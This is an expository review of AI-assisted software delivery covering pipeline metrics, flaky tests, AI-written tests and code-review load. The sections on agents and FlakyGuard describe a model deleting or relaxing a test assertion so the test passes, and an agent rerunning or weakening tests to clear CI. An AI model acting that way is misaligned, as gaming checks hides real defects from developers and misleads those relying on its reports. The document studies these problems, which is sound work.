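CircleCI reports that in September 2025, runs on the main branch were up 26% from a year earlier for the top 5% of teams, flat for the top 10% and down 7% for the median team. It takes this as evidence that AI-driven acceleration amplifies existing strengths in delivery, which is close to DORA's view of AI as an amplifier. CircleCI has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since its annual report ends by promoting its own validation product and the March follow-up promotes another.

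Bowley (2026), in *More code, less delivery*, questions whether the top group shows what CircleCI says it does. That group's pipelines last six seconds on average, hardly enough time to build and test a substantial program. CircleCI's annual report defines throughput as the number of workflows run each day, so throughput measures pipeline activity, not deployments.

Other CircleCI details also suggest that pipeline runs are a poor measure of shipped software. The industries with the highest median throughput include civil engineering and utilities, and CircleCI attributes this to their many small, predictable jobs, such as checking structured data. In the March data, code pushes triggered nearly all of the median team's pipelines, but only 83% in the top 5% and 68% among the 20 busiest organisations. The rest included scheduled jobs and dependency updates. Some of the busiest groups' apparent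 lead in shipped code is therefore automated activity that ships nothing new.

A more basic problem is that CircleCI ranked teams by how many runs they make and compared each year's top group with the previous year's. The two groups may contain different teams, and neither was chosen for good tests or careful review. To test whether projects with strong checks fare better with AI, researchers would have to grade the checks before the projects adopt AI and then follow the same projects.

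### Projects that leave no records

Pipeline data cover only projects that have a pipeline. Shah and colleagues dropped 452 of their initial 2,807 repositories (16%) because they had no GitHub Actions workflow files. Some of these may have used another CI service, but others probably had no automated checks. CircleCI's figures cover only its customers, and mostly exclude single-contributor projects and workflows that rarely run.

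Ehsani and colleagues kept all the repositories and counted failed checks. A pull request in a project without CI has no failed checks, just like one that passed a thorough test suite. Mixing the two could make failed checks look less important for merging than they are in projects that have checks. Comparing projects with and without checks requires an outcome that can be measured in both, such as later bug fixes or reverted changes.

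## Flaky tests: why developers stop believing failures

A developer who has spent an afternoon investigating a false alarm from a flaky test has good reason to doubt the next failure, even though it may be real.

### What makes a test flaky

Suppose the online shop charges cards in the background, and a test checks that an order ends up paid:

```
order = shop.place_order(card)
time.sleep(2)
assert order.status == "paid"
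```

The stand-in for the payment company usually answers within half a second, so the test passes on a developer's laptop. On a busy CI server the answer sometimes takes three seconds, and the test fails because it checks too early. A better test would keep checking until the payment finishes, up to a generous time limit.

The same test could be flaky for other reasons. It might pass only if an earlier test has created the customer, and fail when the tests run in a different order. Another test running at the same time might change the same customer's account. If the test contacts the real payment company, a network fault can make it fail. If it picks a random price, it may sometimes pick zero, which the shop rejects.

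In *Understanding Flaky Tests*, Eck, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked 21 Mozilla developers to classify 200 flaky tests they had fixed. The most common causes were parts of a program interfering with each other while running at the same time (26%), tests that did not wait properly for a result (22%) and tests that accepted too narrow a range of results (17%).

The developers traced about a third of the interference cases, and roughly one in ten of all cases, to faults in the product's own code rather than the test. In the shop, two processes might both update an order, and the slower one might sometimes change "paid" back to "pending". The test would then fail occasionally, as it does on a slow server, but customers' orders would also go wrong.

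### How rare false failures add up

A test suite can raise many false alarms even if each test is very reliable. If n tests each fail falsely with probability p, independently of one another, then

share of sound changes that fail = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails falsely once in 10,000 runs, 9.5% of sound changes will fail. If each test fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, 63% will. The chance that a failure is real also depends on how many changes are broken. Suppose 10% are, and the tests always fail on those. In the less reliable suite, out of every 100 changes, 10 fail because they are broken and about 57 of the other 90 fail falsely, so about 10 failures in 67, or 15%, are real.

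| Tests in the suite | Each test fails falsely | Broken changes | Real failures per 100 changes | False alarms per 100 changes | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | once in 10,000 runs | 10% | 10 | 8.6 | 54% |
| 2,000 | once in 10,000 runs | 10% | 10 | 16.3 | 38% |
| 1,000 | once in 1,000 runs | 10% | 10 | 56.9 | 15% |
| 1,000 | once in 1,000 runs | 20% | 20 | 50.6 | 28% |

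If investigating a failure takes half an hour, a developer with the suite in the first row finds about one real defect per hour of work. With the suite in the third row, finding one takes more than three hours, so developers are tempted to skip the investigation, and on most days skipping it does no harm.

The last row shows what happens if AI-generated changes double the broken share. Failures are then more worth investigating, because 28% of them are real. But the team is unlikely to notice, since the share of changes that fail rises only from 67% to 71%. If the team habitually merges half of all failed changes without investigating them, the number of broken changes it lets through rises from 5 to 10 in every 100 changes.

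AI can also make a test failure less likely to be real without making any code worse. The second row differs from the first only in having twice as many tests, all equally reliable, and the share of failures that are real drops from 54% to 38%. Agents that add many tests could have this effect on a project that does nothing to limit false failures.

The formula overstates the problem when false failures cluster. A network outage may cause fifty tests to fail in the same run, which spoils one run rather than fifty.

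### Rerunning until the tests pass

In *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, Gruber and Fraser (2022) asked 335 professional developers and testers how often they used each of 12 remedies for flaky tests, from 0 ("never") to 4 ("always"). Rerunning the tests had the highest average, 2.8, well ahead of every automated method for finding or repairing flaky tests.

Reruns remove false alarms very effectively if the CI system repeats only the failed test. A test that fails falsely once in 1,000 runs will fail three times in a row about once in a billion attempts. Repeating the whole suite is much less effective because a different test can fail each time. In the project where 63% of sound changes fail, about 25% would still fail all three runs.

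Accepting a pass after retries makes a team more likely to miss a real defect that appears only sometimes, such as the overwritten payment status. Suppose that defect makes its test fail in 30% of runs. A single run misses it 70% of the time. If the team accepts any pass in three attempts, it catches the defect only when all three fail, so it misses the defect about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

Requiring all three runs to pass would cut the misses to 0.7³, or 34%. But applying that rule to the whole suite would cause 95% of sound changes to fail in the less reliable project. Neither rule handles both false alarms and intermittent defects well, because each uses only a few runs of a single change.

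A team can tell them apart with a longer record. According to Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures*, staff open a bug report for each intermittent failure, and regular counts of later failures of the same test appear there. In one example, a test failed 5 times in 2,740 pushes (uploads of new code) over seven days. If that test began failing in 30% of runs, the next weekly count would make the change obvious. The defect would already be in the main branch by then, so a team that combines reruns with such a record is less likely to keep the defect out but still has a good chance of finding it later.

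Some teams avoid reruns by treating a failure as flaky if the failed test doesn't execute any of the changed lines. An engineer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021) warned that this method can fail because of hidden dependencies between projects. For example, if a change breaks another component through a configuration file, the team would dismiss a real failure as flaky.

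### What developers say about trust

Most of the evidence on trust is self-reported by developers. In a separate survey by Eck and colleagues, 73% of 121 respondents mentioned that a flaky test is no longer fully reliable, which is almost true by definition. The researchers add that developers may then disregard the test and miss a real failure, but the survey did not measure how often this had happened.

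Gruber and Fraser came closer by asking about actions, and they measured trust in failures and trust in passes separately. Respondents rated, again on a scale from 0 to 4, how often they saw people rerun a failed test without analysing the failure, and how often they saw people rerun a passing test because they suspected a hidden bug. Among 102 respondents at the carmaker BMW, the averages were 2.54 for failures and 1.54 for passes. Among 233 respondents recruited worldwide through an online research service, the averages were 1.89 for failures and 2.00 for passes, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

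The BMW developers therefore distrust failures more than the worldwide group does. Gruber and Fraser suggest that this is because the BMW developers meet flaky failures more often. Of these developers, 96% used CI, compared with a third of the worldwide group, and 76% said flaky tests very often or always got in the way of merging. This fits the idea that people learn to discount failures after repeated false alarms. However, BMW's developers also work in larger teams and on different kinds of software, and anyone especially annoyed by flaky tests may have been keener to answer. Rerunning a failed test without analysing it also differs from ignoring the failure, because a consistent defect will make the test fail again.

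Interviews show more clearly how distrust spreads through a team. Habchi and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience. Three said that developers are more willing to add or accept flaky tests in a system that already has many. One described repeatedly having to tell new colleagues at a growing start-up that certain failures weren't real. Another said that new contributors to a large open-source project saw the failures, assumed that nobody maintained it properly and gave up.

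Two of the 14 interviewees said that flakiness can hide defects in the product, and a third unintentionally gave an example. When asked how her team had detected a set of flaky tests, she said the failures had appeared at the customer's site. After the customer complained, she reran the relevant test many times and reproduced a real memory fault. These accounts show that flakiness can hide defects, but the researchers chose people with experience of flaky tests, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

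*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 560 academic articles and 91 practitioner sources such as blog posts. Loss of trust in tests or builds comes up repeatedly in both. In the most extreme account, a product manager at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, described organisations where more than half of the tests were flaky and developers hardly wrote tests or looked at the results any more. The review shows that the complaint is widespread, but many of its sources repeat an opinion rather than measure what developers did after a failure.

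### What company records show

Companies have measured how often tests fail falsely more thoroughly than how developers respond. Rasheed and colleagues report that in 2020 one in eleven commits at GitHub had at least one failed build caused by a flaky test. This 9% is close to the false-failure rate of the more reliable 1,000-test suite in the table, where just over half of failures are real. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower figure from Google, where flaky tests caused 3.5% of CI runs to fail. If 10% of changes were broken, about three quarters of failures would be real at Google's rate, and about 69% at the 5% false-failure rate assumed in Alenezi's simulation.

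An older figure from Google seems to suggest the opposite: according to Gruber and Fraser, a flaky test was involved in 84% of the cases where a test there went from passing to failing. But this figure counts changes in individual test results. A flaky test can switch back and forth many times while a lasting defect causes one switch, so flaky tests dominate the count even if they affect few runs. In a study of open-source projects that Rasheed and colleagues cite, flaky tests accounted for only 13% of failed builds. None of these figures measures how often developers dismissed a real failure.

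The study of Mozilla by Eck and colleagues contains some direct evidence that staff mislabelled permanent failures as intermittent. Before the researchers settled on their 200 flaky tests, the developers had returned 248 cases that staff had labelled as intermittent. In 24 of these, almost one in ten, the developer who fixed the problem found a permanent failure. The researchers had selected only cases with a fix, so mislabelled failures that nobody revisited would not appear in the data.

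In *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, Rahman and Rigby (2018) compare the test results of Firefox builds with crash reports from users. They note that developers often release builds despite failing tests. Builds that passed every test had a median of two crash reports. Among builds with at least one failing test, the median was 508 for beta versions and 291 for production versions.

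The difference is very large, but ignored failures may explain only part of it. A build that more people use will receive more crash reports even if its code is no worse, and larger changes may cause both more test failures and more crashes. The comparison also combines flaky tests with tests that failed for a lasting reason. However, Gruber and Fraser say the study also found more crash reports than average for builds with failing flaky tests. The results are a reason to take failing tests seriously before a release, even when some are known to be flaky, but they don't show how many crashes the team would have prevented by investigating each failure.

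Ehsani and colleagues' merge records also show what maintainers did, but a maintainer who merged despite a failed check may have examined the failure and correctly judged it harmless. To measure lost trust, researchers would need to know which failures were real and whether anybody investigated them before merging. They could then test whether developers investigate fewer failures after many false alarms.

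### Quarantine and removal

A team can quarantine a flaky test instead of rerunning it, so that the test no longer blocks merges while somebody looks for the cause. This can restore trust quickly if a few tests cause most of the false alarms. Suppose 990 of a project's 1,000 tests each fail falsely once in 10,000 runs, and the other ten each do so once in ten. About 68% of sound changes then fail. Quarantining the ten worst tests cuts this to 9.4%. If 10% of changes are broken, the share of failures that are real rises from 14% to 54%.

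The drawback is that those ten tests no longer block any changes. Rasheed and colleagues quote an account from Google of a tool that automatically quarantines very flaky tests and opens a bug report for each. According to that account, quarantining a test "could easily mask a real race condition", a defect that depends on which of two operations finishes first. Flaky tests often exercise code where such defects occur, so a quarantine can leave the shop's payment handling unprotected even though the total number of tests hardly changes.

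Only four of Habchi and colleagues' 14 interviewees mentioned using quarantine, and some of them had doubts about it. One warned that developers can abuse it, leaving fewer working tests. Another interviewee objected that it moves the problem from the developer to the user, because the developer no longer sees the failure and the user may encounter the bug. The result depends largely on whether anyone repairs the tests and restores them. At Google's Fuchsia operating-system project, an automated process removes flaky tests from the pre-merge checks and reruns repaired ones before restoring them. A project that has no time to fix its tests will probably keep adding to the quarantine without restoring any.

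Deleting a test permanently removes its protection and any record of later failures. Some interviewees deleted tests that they could not fix, and one preferred deletion because of the burden of keeping them. Deletion makes sense if other tests cover the same behaviour or if the test never checked anything useful. Otherwise, CI results become more reliable, but the team checks less of the code's behaviour.

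Two interviewees worked with a system that scores each test by its past results. One said that when the score showed a 90% chance of flakiness, she could carry on with her day. Such a score saves time, but a developer who relies on it alone will dismiss a real failure if a new change breaks the code that a flaky test covers.

### Do AI-written tests add flakiness?

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files from AI agents and from people in the AIDev collection of pull requests. A program searched 179,732 agent files and 24,941 human files for code that often makes tests flaky, such as fixed delays, random values, reads of the current time, and file or network access. It found an average of 0.44 such patterns per agent file and 0.30 per human file. The agent average was 0.41 in a random sample the same size as the human group.

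These numbers measure risky code, not flaky tests. A test can open a temporary file or use a random value and still give the same result every time. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a second stage that would run 1,000 of the flagged tests from each group 100 times, but report no confirmed rate of flakiness. Their comparison also doesn't adjust for how much test code each file contains. The program recognised assertions in 16% of agents' files and 7% of people's, so agents' files may have contained more risky patterns partly because they contained more test code. People used fixed delays slightly more often than agents did.

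Berndt and colleagues gave existing test files from four database systems to GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024, and asked for extra tests of unusual cases. To measure flakiness directly, they ran each old and new test 30 times and counted a test as flaky if it both passed and failed.

| Database | Flaky existing tests | Flaky tests by GPT-4o | Flaky tests by Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
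| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (0.003%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |

The models' tests were more often flaky in three of the databases, with mixed results for MySQL. Even these small percentages are enough to make a suite unreliable. At the rate for SAP HANA, 1,000 new tests would include about three flaky ones. If each failed in 10% of runs, those three alone would cause 27% of sound changes to fail.

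The comparison is biased against the models because developers have had years to repair or delete flaky tests in the existing suites, while nobody had yet removed them from the new ones. An earlier study that Habchi and colleagues cite found that 75% of 245 flaky tests in Java projects were already flaky when they were added. A fairer comparison would use tests that people had just written.

Thirty runs also miss most rare failures. They have a 96% chance of exposing a test that fails once in ten runs, but only a 3% chance of exposing one that fails once in 1,000. The study therefore provides little evidence about the very rare failures that can make a large suite unreliable.

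Of the 115 flaky tests that the models wrote, 72 relied on the database returning rows in a particular order that they hadn't requested. Another nine came from a single SAP HANA file, where the models reused an existing test function that was already causing flakiness. The rest had various other causes.

Berndt and colleagues tested how readily models copy such faults. They gave every existing test in the SAP HANA and MySQL files a check that failed at random half of the time. GPT-4o copied the check into 69% of its new tests for SAP HANA and 42% of those for MySQL. Mistral Large copied it into 78% and 58%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the models relied more on the examples for SAP HANA because its private source code was not in their training data.

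This is the most directly relevant evidence on AI-written tests for weak projects. A model that follows a project's existing style can spread bad testing habits as well as good ones, so the same model may add more false alarms where the suite is already flaky. However, the planted check was much cruder than most real causes of flakiness, and the models wrote tests without running them. A current agent that runs its tests several times before proposing them might notice a check that fails half the time.

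Teams can do the same screening themselves, which takes computing time but doesn't reduce protection. Berndt and colleagues describe an earlier project at Meta in which engineers ran each model-written test five times before showing it to developers. Five runs have only a 41% chance of exposing a test that fails one time in ten. One of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees expected a new test to pass 1,000 runs on various devices and settings, which would have a 63% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 1,000 runs.

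### How language models handle flaky tests

A coding agent whose pull request fails CI has to judge whether its change caused the failure. If it reruns the tests until they pass, a defect that makes 30% of runs fail has a 99.8% chance of getting through within five attempts. The agent could also weaken the test, or read the code and dismiss a real failure as flaky.

It is hard to tell whether a test is flaky by reading only its code. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to label tests as flaky or not without running them. Even the best combination of model and instructions did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers also read 50 flaky tests and concluded that the code often doesn't contain enough information for a person to tell either. For instance, the cause might be in a helper function that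 the test calls. An agent that can read logs, look up past results and run the test again has much more evidence.

Models do better when they know that a test is flaky and can study how it fails. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair tool of the same name at the ride-hailing company Uber. The tool runs a reported test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure. If the failure does not recur, it runs the surrounding group of tests in the same way. It records which functions the test calls, and a language model picks out the relevant ones and proposes a change to the test. The tool then runs the changed test as many times as before and sends the change to a developer if every run passes.

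Over six months, FlakyGuard tried to fix 1,115 flaky tests and reproduced the failures of 798. It produced fixes for 380 of these, and developers accepted 197, or 18% of the original tests. This is useful for a chore that many teams put off, but most of the flaky tests remained.

Successful repeat runs do not prove that a repair is sound. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 times in a row with no repair. More seriously, a repair can stop the failures by making the test check less. In one example in *FlakyGuard*, a test expected a certain function to run once, but the function ran in the background and sometimes hadn't started when the test ended. A model given only the test code first tried to delete the expectation, then relaxed it so that the test would pass whether or not the function ran. The relaxed test would miss a later defect that stopped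 the function from running. When the model was also given the product's code, it made the test wait for the function and kept the check.

FlakyGuard is allowed to change only tests, so it cannot fix a product defect that makes a test flaky. If a model makes such a test pass every time, it removes a real warning about the defect.

Developers at Uber decided which repairs to merge and rejected almost half of them. One major reason was that the tool chose an easier fix, such as making a background function optional, when developers wanted a more thorough one, such as waiting for the function. A handful of fixes changed what the test checked, in some cases by removing assertions. A weakened test can pass every rerun, so developers had to read the changes closely to catch these fixes.

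## Code review: large patches and quick approval

Review can find problems that running the tests does not reveal, as it did with the weakened tests at Uber. A test compares what the code does with an expected result, so it cannot show that the expected result is wrong or that a case is missing.

Suppose an agent working on the online shop misreads "free delivery on orders of €50 or more" as "more than €50" and writes tests to match. Only someone who knows what the shop promised will notice. The agent might also write a second function for delivery charges instead of using the existing one. Every test would pass, but a developer who later corrects one function may leave the other wrong. Tests also won't cover a customer who cancels while the payment is still pending if nobody has considered that case, but a reviewer might ask about it.

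Reviewers at one large software company say they now spend more of their effort on such questions. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers there in summer 2026. Of the 322 who compared their reviewing with how they reviewed before AI, 71% agreed it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. Some of this work used to happen before review, since 44% said authors now discuss design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed.

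### Patch size and reading speed

To find a design problem or a missing case, a reviewer has to work out how the changed lines affect each other and the rest of the program. Longer patches have more of these interactions to check, and reading faster leaves less time for each one. Reviewers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of defects as patches get longer or as they read faster.

The best-known figures on review size and speed come from a 2006 analysis of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It led to the advice that reviewers should read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, and no faster than about 500 lines an hour. In the weak project described at the start, a colleague approved 900 lines after four minutes. At 500 lines an hour, the review would have taken nearly two hours.

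These thresholds are rough guides. The analysis counted only the defects that reviewers found, and nobody knew how many they had missed. A large patch may yield few defects per line because much of it is mechanical, such as a renamed variable in fifty files. Reviewers may also read quickly because the code is simple. The figures describe code that people wrote, usually with a colleague available to explain it.

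A recent experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers knew which changes were wrong. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, and varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited a person or AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while the label had no statistically supported effect. Complexity is not the same as length, but the result supports the idea that reviewers miss more when there is more to understand.

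Studies differ on whether AI makes patches larger. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites some in which agents' pull requests were larger than people's and others in which they were smaller and more focused. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests labelled as AI-authored at one company had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the rest. The average difference was about 56%, close to the 50% that Alenezi assumed in his simulation.

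*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents and people added almost the same number of lines per changed file in popular Python projects, averaging 23.8 and 23.0 respectively. An agent's pull request could still be larger if it changed more files. Differences in the agents, projects and tasks studied may explain other disagreements. A team can easily measure its own patches, which is safer than assuming that either result applies to it.

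### A company that aimed to double its output

The July 2026 study by He and colleagues covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. The data runs from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers had the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

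Output per active developer doubled by the tenth month. Total output rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
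| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests after the target, even though the percentages fell, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 39 received a written comment from a reviewer and 11 had no human review. Afterward, the volume was 3.1 times as high, and the equivalent figures were roughly 65 and 99.

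A reviewer who approves a patch without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add, or the automated reviewer may have already raised the obvious problems. Late in the period, the company chose to let AI approve some changes, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate. The study had no comparison company, and He and colleagues describe these trends without attributing them to the target.

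Careful review became slower at the company, and a larger share of changes skipped it. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a written comment from a person took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold climbed to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped this kind of review.

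The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas reversals and bug fixes should both have increased if thinner review had let many more defects through. He and colleagues also found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging another of their own from the same month and of similar size. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Busy developers open more of everything, so the researchers used new features as a baseline for activity unrelated to defects. They put the remaining difference at 0.3 points (simple subtraction gives 0.5), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.78).

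This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the estimate is imprecise. A difference of 0.3 points with that p-value is compatible with anything from about two points fewer fixes to two points more. The test also leaves out fixes by colleagues and does not show whether a fix repaired that particular change. Most importantly, it compares AI-labelled changes with others merged in the same month. If hurried review let more defects through in both groups, the difference between them could still be zero. The study did not measure how good the company's tests were, so strong tests may have caught what reviewers missed.

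### Cautious answers and friendly comments

Reviewers say they are wary of AI-generated changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners on how likely they would be to accept different kinds of change without asking for more explanation if CI had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
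|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |

Willingness was lower for AI changes in every row. The gap was largest for restructuring, where a passing CI run means little unless the existing tests cover the old behaviour. Every respondent answered about human changes first, and the AI question put more emphasis on human explanation. Both choices could have widened the gaps, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

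*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports that 64.9% of respondents to the same survey initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, and 19.4% said they would block a human one.

Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's work, which showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Yet in the one repository where the researchers measured duplication, agents' new functions resembled existing ones more closely than people's did, with an average score of 0.29 compared with 0.15. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

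Tone is weak evidence for that. Reviewers may have no reason to get angry with a program, and they can request major changes calmly. The classifier was trained on general English, so it may misclassify technical discussion. It also has nothing to classify when a reviewer approves a change without comment, which is the behaviour that matters most here.

Reviewers can be cautious in a survey and hasty at work. A respondent imagines one pull request with no others waiting, while a reviewer at work may have twenty. Even the cautious respondents would approve many routine changes with little scrutiny. About six in ten would accept AI-written tests without explanation, although such tests often check little. Reviewers who would block a change over a doubt still have to read it closely enough to notice a reason for doubt.

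At the company that doubled its output, reviewers were somewhat more careful with each AI-labelled pull request than with other changes at the time. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that the AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. But the share of all changes that received a written comment fell by almost half, because the number of changes grew so much.

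### From volume to approval without reading

In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues proposed an explanation based on what practitioners write about review. They collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a diagram of causes and effects by hand. In one chain, agents produce changes faster than people can review them, so each reviewer has more to read, gets tired and loses the motivation to do the job well. Reviewers then start to skim and eventually approve changes without really reading them.

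The diagram shows two shortcuts. A heavy review load can lead to skimming even if reviewers aren't tired, and polished code can make them relax. Suspicion of AI instead makes reviewers read more closely, which also slows them down.

The diagram is a set of hypotheses. Many of the documents come from early adopters or companies that sell review tools, and a claim isn't more likely to be true because hundreds of people repeat it. Researchers have measured some of the links in the diagram, though.

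*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset. From the first half of their reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. In the same repositories, approval of human pull requests fell over the first half of 2025, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

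Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain this better than justified trust does, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers who find fewer problems approve more and comment less. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

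Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in a different collection of GitHub projects. More than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the human level of about 14%. Both results can be true, because a project may start reviewing every agent pull request while its reviewers look less closely at each one. The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who had asked for the change was the only person who examined it in 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones.

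| Proposed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More changes give each reviewer more work | Measured at one company, where the load doubled (He and colleagues) |
| More work makes reviewers tired or less motivated | Practitioners' opinions only (Agarwal and colleagues) |
| Tired reviewers skim | Practitioners' opinions only |
| More work leads to less scrutiny, for whatever reason | Partly measured: fewer comments per change, but better code or automated review could also explain this |
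| Polished code leads to less scrutiny | Suggested by Huang and colleagues, not measured |
| Less scrutiny lets more defects through | Older evidence on reading speed; no clear rise in reversals or repairs at the company that doubled its output |

Fatigue is the least certain step in this causal chain. The remedy depends on whether reviewers are tired or short of time, because shorter sessions or more variety would address fatigue, but reviewers who lack time need fewer changes to read.

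### Longer queues or shorter reviews

Suppose a team receives 40 pull requests a week and its reviewers have 20 hours to review them, which allows 30 minutes for each. If the number of pull requests then rises to 3.1 times its old level and total reviewing time to 1.5 times, as happened at the company above, the team will have 124 pull requests a week and 30 hours to review them. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 62 hours.

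If reviewers keep spending 30 minutes on each pull request, they finish 60 a week and the queue grows by 64. After four weeks, 256 pull requests are waiting, which is more than four weeks of work. Changes go out of date, and managers press for faster approval. If reviewers instead keep up with new pull requests, they have about 14.5 minutes for each. If the average patch also grows from 100 lines to 150, their reading speed rises from 200 lines an hour to about 620, which is above the old limit of 500.

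The team could also review 60 pull requests properly and approve the other 64 unread. Suppose a 30-minute review catches 30% of the defects that tests miss, and a 15-minute review catches half as many. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 124 pull requests would then catch 15% of those defects, and spending 30 minutes on a random 60 would catch almost the same share, 14.5%. But if reviewers can identify the riskiest 60, and these contain 80% of the defects, they would catch 24%.

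The cost of each choice depends on the tests. The table assumes that the 124 pull requests contain 31 defects.

| What reviewers do | Defects that escape if tests catch 80% | Defects that escape if tests catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything for 30 minutes and let the queue grow | 4.3 | 17.4 |
| Read the riskiest 60 for 30 minutes and approve the rest unread | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Read everything for 14.5 minutes | 5.3 | 21.1 |

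When reviewers skim patches to clear the queue, about one more defect gets through in the project with strong tests and nearly four more in the project with weak ones. The time saved is the same in both projects, and so is the percentage increase in defects, about 21%. In practice, skimming may also lower the catch rate more in the weak project, because its reviewers have to look for routine errors that tests would have found and have less time left for questions of design.

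Strong tests do not make quick approval completely safe. Hurried review does equal harm in both projects when the agent's own tests repeat its mistake, as with the misread delivery rule.

### Size limits and review by risk

A common response is to limit the size of pull requests. Many reviewers already apply an informal limit. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 51.0% of respondents said they were more likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-authored pull request that wasn't divided into clear parts. In Alenezi's simulation, small changes were one of only two capabilities that reduced the number of failures AI added.

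A limit helps most when it removes unnecessary work. In the shop's weak project, a rule against unrelated edits would have spared the reviewer from reading most of the nine hundred lines. Splitting nine hundred necessary lines into nine pull requests doesn't reduce the reading, although each part may be easier to understand. Splitting them can also hide a poor design, because no reviewer sees the whole change.

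Splitting a large patch also multiplies CI runs. If flaky tests cause 40% of CI runs on correct code to fail, nine small pull requests produce an average of 3.6 false alarms, compared with 0.4 for one large pull request. A project with an unreliable test suite should expect these extra false alarms and may need to repair or quarantine its flakiest tests before splitting patches.

Neither kind of size limit stops an agent from opening more pull requests than people can read. Some respondents therefore suggested limiting how many AI-authored pull requests one contributor may have open at once. This slows the work down, but the wait comes before the agent has written the code, when the plan is still easy to change. The limit also gives contributors a reason to check their own changes before asking someone else to review them.

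In review by risk, a team decides in advance which changes people will read, because they cannot read everything. Respondents proposed, for example, that someone responsible for security should approve any AI-authored change to logins or permissions. Agarwal and colleagues expect such a policy to shorten waits if only important changes need human review, and to lengthen them if every change does. None of this work tests whether the policy keeps defects out.

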